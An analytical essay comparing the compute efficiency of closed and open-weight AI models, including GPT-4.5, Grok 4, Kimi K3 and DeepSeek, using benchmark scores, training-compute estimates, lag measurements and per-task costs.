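Stored knowledge may still help when a search is hard to phrase. A programmer who has never heard of a library is unlikely to look it up. Similarly, a model that doesn't know about the library could miss the best solution.

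### Hard reasoning and long tasks

The gain of about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond adds up to about 24 points a year with no increase in model size, so much of the ability to answer hard science questions fits into fewer parameters. At any given time, though, larger models usually do better, as the larger R1 students did on the same test.

The Densing Law is less informative about reasoning models, which can make up for a small size by generating more tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions compare the inference compute a reference model would need with the compute a model actually uses. This would count the extra tokens, so a small model that needs ten times as many would no longer look ten times as efficient.

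Their five tests also consist of short, separate problems, while an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9 percent of steps right completes a 200-step task 82 percent of the time, while one that gets 99 percent right completes it 13 percent of the time. Two models could therefore get almost equal scores on a short test and perform very differently as agents, though an agent that can detect and correct its mistakes would fail less often.

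## Are the largest closed models inefficient?

People who call the largest closed models inefficient may be making any of three claims:

- **Wasted training compute:** the developer could have reached the same capability with a smaller training run.
- **High running costs:** a smaller model with the same capability would use less compute per task.
- **Poor proportions:** the developer split its compute badly, either between parameters and training tokens or between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

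A model can be inefficient to train but efficient to run. A heavily overtrained model, for instance, uses extra training compute so that it needs less compute when it runs.

Release date also matters, because training methods improve so quickly that almost any model looks inefficient next to one from a year later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out less than four months after Claude 3 Opus, scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and cost a fifth as much per output token ($15 per million, against $75). Anthropic could not have built 3.5 Sonnet with the methods it had when it trained Opus, so a fair test compares models from about the same time.

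### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 has the higher ECI score from Epoch AI (150.0, against 137.6 for GPT-4.5), but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute in its final training run. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training used 100 to 200 times as much compute as Kimi K2's, or about 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be roughly five to nine times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

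Epoch AI attributes the difference to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustrative example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an older kind of model with $200 million and $2 million. The estimated tenfold reduction is based on limited data and varies between tests.

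OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because a larger model needs more time and compute to attempt the training tasks, and because OpenAI didn't have enough good post-training data. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon.

GPT-4.5 was inefficient even when it came out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7 on the ECI, five points higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of the forum estimate for GPT-4.5, which is also a guess. But o1 writes long reasoning before it answers, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

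GPT-4.5's performance looks more normal when compared with that of other models that don't reason at length. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. It finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as would be expected from this trend for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute.

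The ECI scores show a similar pattern. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores 13.6 points above the 8-billion-parameter version, or about eight points for each tenfold increase in compute if Meta trained both on the same number of tokens. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above the original GPT-4, but only part of that gain came from the extra compute, because OpenAI also had two years of better data and methods. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a cheaper model, less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5, and it scored practically the same, at 137.5.

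GPT-4.5's poor reputation came partly from its coding ability. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nicknamed "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". On the ECI, which measures more than coding, that version of Claude scored 134.3, three points below GPT-4.5, a difference within statistical error.

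Although GPT-5's training run was smaller, Epoch AI thinks the model probably took more compute in total, including experiments. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs or serving users. Even a wasteful final run is therefore a fairly small part of what a leading developer spends.

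### Grok and Llama 4 Behemoth

Epoch AI, discussing models trained with a lot of compute, calls xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 "probably also inefficient for their size". It doesn't give a calculation, but ECI scores offer some support. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July 2025, slightly below the 147.1 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April, and GPT-5 reached 150.0 in August.

Outsiders can't determine how wasteful Grok 4 was because they don't know precisely how much compute xAI used to train it. Transformer reports that some people think xAI may have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, Grok 4 took between 1.5 and 15 times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored three points lower. That would be a serious waste at the high end of the range, but an ordinary difference between two companies at the low end.

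Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. He said algorithms are hard to develop, while money is costly but easy to use. A late entrant may accept an inefficient training run because it can buy processors faster than it can match its rivals' research. The run did produce a strong model, Grok 4. Transformer writes that experts did not rate it markedly above Claude Opus 4, but it scores 3.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a difference larger than the statistical error.

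Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is harder to judge because Meta never released it, so it has no independent score. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat the best rival models on benchmarks. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Meta had planned to publish Behemoth's parameters, so an open-weight project had the same problem that critics attribute to closed ones.

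### Cheaper models close behind the flagships

Developers often sell a cheaper model that scores almost as well as their best one. The table shows seven such pairs, with ECI scores from Epoch AI, which is independent of the developers.

| Flagship | ECI | Cheaper model | ECI | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | Same day |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | Grok 4 Fast | 144.6 | 72 days |
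| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5 mini | 145.9 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 | 29 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 149.3 | 12 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 45 days |

The median gap is 2.4 points, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Most of the gaps are within statistical error, but both OpenAI mini models are clearly weaker than their flagships. A few smaller models have scored higher than their larger versions. Grok-3 mini beat Grok 3 by two points, and Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, beat Inkling by 1.4, though these differences are also within statistical error.

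Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5, at its highest effort setting, came within 0.5 percent of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, at half the cost per task. It also reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at just over a third of the cost. Opus 5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

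Opus 5's lower token price explains all of its saving over Fable 5 on CursorBench but only part of it on OSWorld. On CursorBench, Opus 5 cost half as much at half the price per token, which implies that the two models used about the same number of tokens. On OSWorld, it cost a third as much, which implies that it used about 30 percent fewer tokens. That would be a gain in efficiency if Opus 5 uses no more compute per token than Fable 5, but Anthropic has not published either model's active parameters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* adds that Opus 5 still cost more per task than most other models.

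Price is a poor guide to size, even for one company's models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters but costs $2 and $10, a cut that may partly reflect its more efficient attention. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that DeepSeek priced R1 as a discount substitute for closed models, but Moonshot did not price K3 that way. The Decoder describes Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists cost cuts among the changes in Anthropic's September release, which included Fable 5.1.

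The autumn models fit the same pattern but provide even less evidence about size. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, and GPT-6.1 Sol is half the price of Opus 5.5. Buyers can use scores and prices to judge which model is the better deal, but without parameter counts they can't tell which needs less compute.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives firmer evidence because its size is public. It scored 140.7 in August 2025, three points above GPT-4.5, and uses 5.1 billion parameters per token. If GPT-4.5 had only 100 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b could generate almost 20 times as many tokens with the same compute. It would probably need less compute for many tasks even when it reasons at length. But it came out more than five months after GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show that OpenAI could have built such a model instead.

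### Reasons for building a large model anyway

If large models reach new capabilities first, a cheaper model that catches up two months later is not evidence of waste. Recent ECI results support the premise that large models get there first. Since GPT-5, every new record has gone to a top-tier model such as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Fable 5, and none to a model sold as a mini, Flash or Sonnet version. In 2024, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all set records on Epoch AI's lists for reasoning or non-reasoning models. "Pro" versions also use more compute per answer, so their records are not due to size alone.

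Catching up can also take less compute than leading. Interconnects argues that American companies put much of their effort into large new steps, while Chinese companies focus on reaching a level that someone else has already shown to be possible. Part of a flagship model's compute therefore goes to finding out what works. The difference in compute between leader and follower doesn't show how much of the leader's compute was necessary.

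A large model may also justify its training compute by helping to train smaller ones. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) discusses Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced but never released. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model performed well and that Anthropic used it to generate training data and rate answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg and The Information instead reported that leading developers' large training runs had been disappointing. Lee suggests that both accounts could be true. If Opus had been much better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI did with its $200-a-month subscription for the best version of o1.

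Training a teacher can save compute overall if it helps train enough students. Suppose training the teacher takes 10²⁶ FLOP and its outputs reduce the compute needed for a good student from 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Each student then saves 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so four students save more compute than training the teacher took, not counting the compute needed to write the training data. A developer that updates several small models a year could reach that number, and any direct use of the teacher would be an added benefit. The assumed fourfold reduction is consistent with the several-fold gain that Epoch AI considers likely for distillation, but no closed developer has published the real numbers.

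Large models also hold more facts, and this advantage has the best direct evidence. *JFinBench* (2026) tests models with questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams. For nine open-weight models working without search or other tools, scores had a correlation of 0.82 with total parameters. Missing knowledge was the most common cause of errors for most models. With only nine models, however, the 95 percent confidence interval for such a correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.96.

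The same test shows that size alone does not determine a model's score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4, which have about twice as many parameters. K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size, a gain the paper attributes to better post-training.

*K2-Horizon* reports a similar split for a model with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active. The model scored within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every test and outscored Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on two tests of tool use and software work. It trailed the closed GPT-5.6 Luna on factual accuracy and long documents. OpenAI hasn't published Luna's size, so the result is only weak evidence that Luna's better factual accuracy comes from being larger.

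In 2025, the supply of processors often limited how large models could be. You, writing in Transformer, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. He did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. OpenAI's move to a smaller GPT-5 therefore doesn't prove that it considered large models a mistake.

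Developers also could not keep getting gains from post-training with little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it matches pre-training after eight months, and any further increase then takes as much compute as a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which would confirm or refute this prediction.

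### Open-weight flagships are growing too

Open-weight developers have also made their largest models bigger whenever they could afford to, which suggests that size is not mainly a bad habit of rich closed companies.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion | 140.6 |
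| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 149.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 157.3 |

The largest model's total parameter count grew 4.2-fold in 19 months, or about 2.5-fold a year. For most of that time, developers added experts but kept active parameters low, so compute per token hardly rose. K3, however, has three times as many active parameters as K2. Interconnects reports that Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, in the same month.

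Moonshot presents this growth as a deliberate choice. Its technical report, which genaiassembling summarises, distinguishes between compute used before a model is deployed, mainly for pre-training, and compute used afterwards for reasoning and long tasks. The report counts reinforcement learning as part of the second kind. Open-weight developers had quickly increased the second kind, but most of their models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if everyone applies similar post-training to base models of similar size, their results will converge and the strongest closed models will pull further ahead.

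Moonshot had an interest in this argument because it was selling the largest open-weight model, but the results partly support the argument. K3 scored 6.3 points higher than Kimi K2.6, which came out three months earlier with about a trillion parameters. At the usual rate of progress, three months would add about 3.5 points. But Moonshot also claims that better methods made K3's training 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If K3 and K2 trained on the same number of tokens, K3 used 3.2 times the raw compute. Together, the two factors would be equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute, and the larger run would account for slightly more than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

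DeepSeek's results suggest the opposite. With V4, it concentrated on processing long texts more efficiently and kept the number of active parameters low. An update of its small model, V4 Flash, scored 154.4 at the end of July 2026, five points above V4 Pro and three below K3. The update came two weeks after K3 and scored within statistical error of it, and if it kept the original's 284 billion parameters, it is a tenth of K3's size. The gap to K3 is slightly wider than the median gap for the closed pairs but well within their range, so closed developers are not the only ones whose large flagship has a much smaller rival close behind it.

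K3 also shows that catching up through size has limits. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI scores it at 157.3, below Fable 5 at 162.5 and Sol at 161.1.

### How well the charge holds up

OpenAI and xAI probably wasted training compute on GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and Meta may have done so on Behemoth. OpenAI had found a better method before it released GPT-4.5, though perhaps not before it committed to the training run. There is no good evidence either way for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. To settle the question, their developers would have to publish the date training began and the total training compute, including compute for reinforcement learning and any teacher models. Outsiders could then compare each model with others whose training started at about the same time.

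The claim that the largest closed models are inefficient is best supported on running costs, but only after a cheaper model has caught up. A customer who kept using Fable 5 for general work after Opus 5 came out paid twice as much per token for almost the same broad capability. Fable 5 probably also used more compute, but to confirm this, the developer would need to disclose the active parameters and the average number of tokens per completed task, since multiplying the two gives the approximate compute. On work that depends on rare facts, the larger model might still need less compute than a smaller one that has to search.

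A poor balance between parameters, training tokens and post-training is the hardest inefficiency to detect from outside. GPT-4.5 had too little post-training by the standards of a few months later, and Moonshot thinks open-weight developers made the opposite mistake. A closed model's scores don't show whether it has too many parameters for its training tokens, because moderate errors in size barely change the loss. Outsiders would need to know the total and active parameters, the number of unique and repeated tokens, and how much use the developer expected. Expected use matters because the same model can be too large for a free chatbot and the right size for a teacher model with few users.

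## Do open-weight developers get more capability from their compute?

Open-weight developers publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the training compute. Their best models have trailed the best closed models by a few months while using roughly a tenth of the compute. Open-weight developers may have better methods, but it may also be easier to match an existing capability than to reach it first, or the tests may overstate how good their models are.

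### Lags and gaps

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
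|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, the figures for K3.1 Pro and Ergo had risen to 93 and 177 days, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

On the same date, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, against 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in days stays the same, because an older closed model was still the first to reach the open-weight model's score. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old, but nobody knows yet how long open-weight developers will take to match Fable 5.2.

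A gap in points also depends on which tests are used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts K3 three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index at the start of September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an 18-point gap in November, with K3.1 Pro at 47 and the leader at 65. By then, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

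How much capability a lag represents depends on the pace of progress. Mozilla, which promotes open models, calculates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In Mozilla's data, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If it doubled every 3.9 months, as Mozilla finds for open-weight models, the same lag would mean tasks 2.2 times as long.

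*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464. A percentage can make such a gap look smaller than it is, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. By the usual formula for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

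Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, its estimate was about three months. The average covers many skills, and the lag is longer for some. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

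Mozilla's comparisons are just as uneven. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. But on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) measured how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading closed model of each period. They used new tests for each period because old tests stop distinguishing between the best models. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 on agent tasks. The time to catch up has roughly halved with each period. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by the time Moonshot matched Opus 4.5, so the catch-up time does not measure how far open-weight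 models are behind the frontier.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. Raschka puts the original version 130 days behind, exactly the time between the release of OpenAI's o1-preview and that of R1. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May 2025 update.

### Training for the tests

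A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making it much more useful. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can build reinforcement-learning tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmark. Training on these tasks raises the model's score more than its performance on other work. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests SemiAnalysis selected, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

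Private tests reduce the problem because developers can't see the questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. He found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A US government study from May 2026 found a gap similar to the private-test gap. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese developers may be unintentionally teaching to the test.

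Closed developers can train for benchmarks too, so the difference between public and private tests shows only how much more open-weight models benefit from it. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and badly configured hosting may also lower some private scores.

### Training compute at similar scores

The best-known comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute for reinforcement learning.

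Epoch AI lists training compute for several later models. The scores below come from its May 2026 edition, so some differ slightly from other editions. The figure for GLM-5 comes from the usual formula.

| Model | Type | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed, US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | Open-weight, China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
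| Grok 4 | Closed, US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open-weight, China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight, US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed, China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight, China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
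| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight, China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
| GLM-5 | Open-weight, China | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. DeepSeek's methods were clearly good, but this doesn't show that they were better than the methods Anthropic was using by May.

Judging by Meta's Llama 3.1 models, a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be about eight ECI points behind. This is a fairer baseline for open-weight models, which trail closed models by the same eight points on average.

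Kimi K2.5 did somewhat better. GPT-5.2, the best standard OpenAI model at the time, scored 153.7, or 5.5 points more. If OpenAI used as much compute for GPT-5.2 as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, about 11 times K2.5's, we would expect a gap of 8.4 points between equally efficient developers. The actual gap was 2.9 points smaller, which corresponds to a factor of 10^(2.9/8) ≈ 2.3 in compute. That would be a real advantage for K2.5, but the estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI has not published the compute for either of its models, the figure of eight points per tenfold increase in compute comes from one family of models, and K2.5's score alone is uncertain by several points.

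An advantage of this size could disappear if public benchmarks overstate the capability of open-weight models. If their true lag is nine months instead of five, as the private tests suggest, they are four months further behind than public scores imply. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is about 4.7 points, equivalent to a nearly fourfold difference in compute.

The newest open-weight models may also use much more compute. Moonshot hasn't published how many tokens it trained K3 on, but the model has 104 billion active parameters, so pre-training would have taken about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used as many tokens as Kimi K2, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ if it used as many as GLM-5. So part of K3's rise to within a few points of Fable 5 probably came from a larger training run.

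### What whole companies use

A single training run uses a small part of a developer's compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing power each company was using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The estimate is 1.2 million for Anthropic, with a range of 0.8 to 1.7 million, and about 1.7 million for OpenAI. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users that year.

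Estimates for China as a whole are rougher. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Differences in spending are a poor measure of efficiency. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* reports that Chinese technology companies planned to invest less than a tenth as much in data centres in 2026 as American ones. Some of that difference exists because land and labour cost less in China, and because export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the most expensive processors.

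Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to find out how two Chinese companies divide their research compute. They converted each released model's training compute into dollars with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a processor can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H800 processors, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the formula gives about 4.5 million GPU hours at 25 percent utilisation. At $2 per GPU hour, the run would cost about $9 million.

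| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs went to Hailuo 02, a video model. Without the Hailuo models, the figure falls to 12.2 percent. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because experiments leave processors idle more often.

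The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at these three companies, its total research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover all the models a company released over a year. OpenAI's $5 billion research budget also covers a full year of research, so a closer comparison for the $5.6 million is the roughly $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, which is still far more.

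### The claim of a four- to sevenfold advantage

Supporters of the efficiency argument say that scarce compute forced Chinese developers to find better methods. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune's Osmonbekov that these developers had found ways to cut the computation in attention by an order of magnitude "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique". Published designs such as multi-head latent attention support his claim for long texts, but they don't show that closed developers lack similar methods.

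Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, put a number on the advantage. They visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations and concluded that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from a unit of compute as scaling laws would predict. Their argument, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), runs as follows:

1. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to about as much compute as American developers had two years earlier.
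2. If half of it served users, the remainder for training was about what American developers had in mid-2023.
3. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models would therefore be at least two years behind.
4. They are three to six months behind according to DeepSeek, or eight months according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
5. Greater efficiency must explain the difference.

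A simple conversion from months to compute gives a range close to theirs. A lag of six to eight months instead of 24 leaves 16 to 18 months unexplained. If a leading developer's compute grows three- to fourfold a year, it grows by a factor of 4.3 to 8 in that time.

The third step of the argument is weak because it depends on training methods staying equally efficient over time. Methods improve every year, in the United States as well as in China, so a model trained with mid-2023 compute and late-2025 methods should be far better than the models of mid-2023. It is wrong to count all of this progress as a Chinese advantage, as the argument does.

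The same reasoning would also give OpenAI's later model a large advantage over its earlier one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over four times as much as gpt-oss-120b, yet gpt-oss-120b, released more than two years later, scores about 15 ECI points higher. A valid test would compare Chinese developers with American ones that had the same compute at the same time.

The expected lag also varies with the method used to convert compute into time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years. It doesn't treat DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 as strong evidence of Chinese efficiency. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that a sixteenfold lead should be worth 13 months and that distillation recovers about half of this.

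| Basis for the estimate | Compute lead | Expected lag with equal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Azhar and Petrovic, in Huxiu | 8 times | at least 24 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| Institute for Progress, in Heffernan | 16 times | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 scores and recent ECI growth | 10 times | 7 months |

The observed lag is four to ten months, depending on the test. Chinese developers seem to have a large advantage under the first conversion but little or none under the last. The last conversion has the best basis because it uses models that Meta trained with similar methods and different amounts of compute, but one model family from 2024 is too little evidence to settle the question.

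### Whether following explains the rest

In its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI argues that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can't close the gap through efficiency alone. A method helps it catch up only if its rivals gain less from that method. If they all double their efficiency, the tenfold difference remains. The essay examines three ways a smaller developer might gain more.

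A developer with less compute could invent better methods. It has a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and it loses less from a failed training run than a large company does. But finding good methods takes experiments, which also need compute, and some innovations help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer design, modern scaling laws and reasoning models.

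A smaller developer could also copy others' discoveries. Seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, academics had built a similar system called RoseTTAFold without knowing most of the details. By Epoch AI's estimates, RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute but scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Larger developers can copy smaller ones too. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need about three months to train a model with it.

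Distillation is the only route to greater efficiency that clearly favours developers behind the frontier, because a leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which alone could account for the factor of 2.3 in the calculation for Kimi K2.5.

The essay is more convincing on copying and distillation than on invention. High salaries and past discoveries don't show who is improving efficiency faster now, because closed developers rarely publish their recent methods. Epoch AI says its evidence is limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough by a smaller developer.

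The spending figures are a weak test of whether a company learns from the leaders. One that does should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, are too few to settle the question.

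### What prices show about serving costs

Artificial Analysis tracks the average cost per task in its tests, which depends on both the price of a token and the number of tokens a model uses. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the average was $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable 5, $0.95 for Moonshot's K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model. Fable 5 was about three times as expensive as K3, but K3 was about 24 times as expensive as DeepSeek's model. K3 and DeepSeek's model both have open weights, so open weights can't be the main reason for DeepSeek's low cost.

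The price advantage of the top open-weight models also changes quickly. Mozilla calculates that K3 scored two points lower than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index at 30 percent of the price. Compared with the closed leader in September, it scored three points lower at 60 percent of the price. The savings can be larger for less demanding work. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled "reasonably well" about 75 percent of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models.

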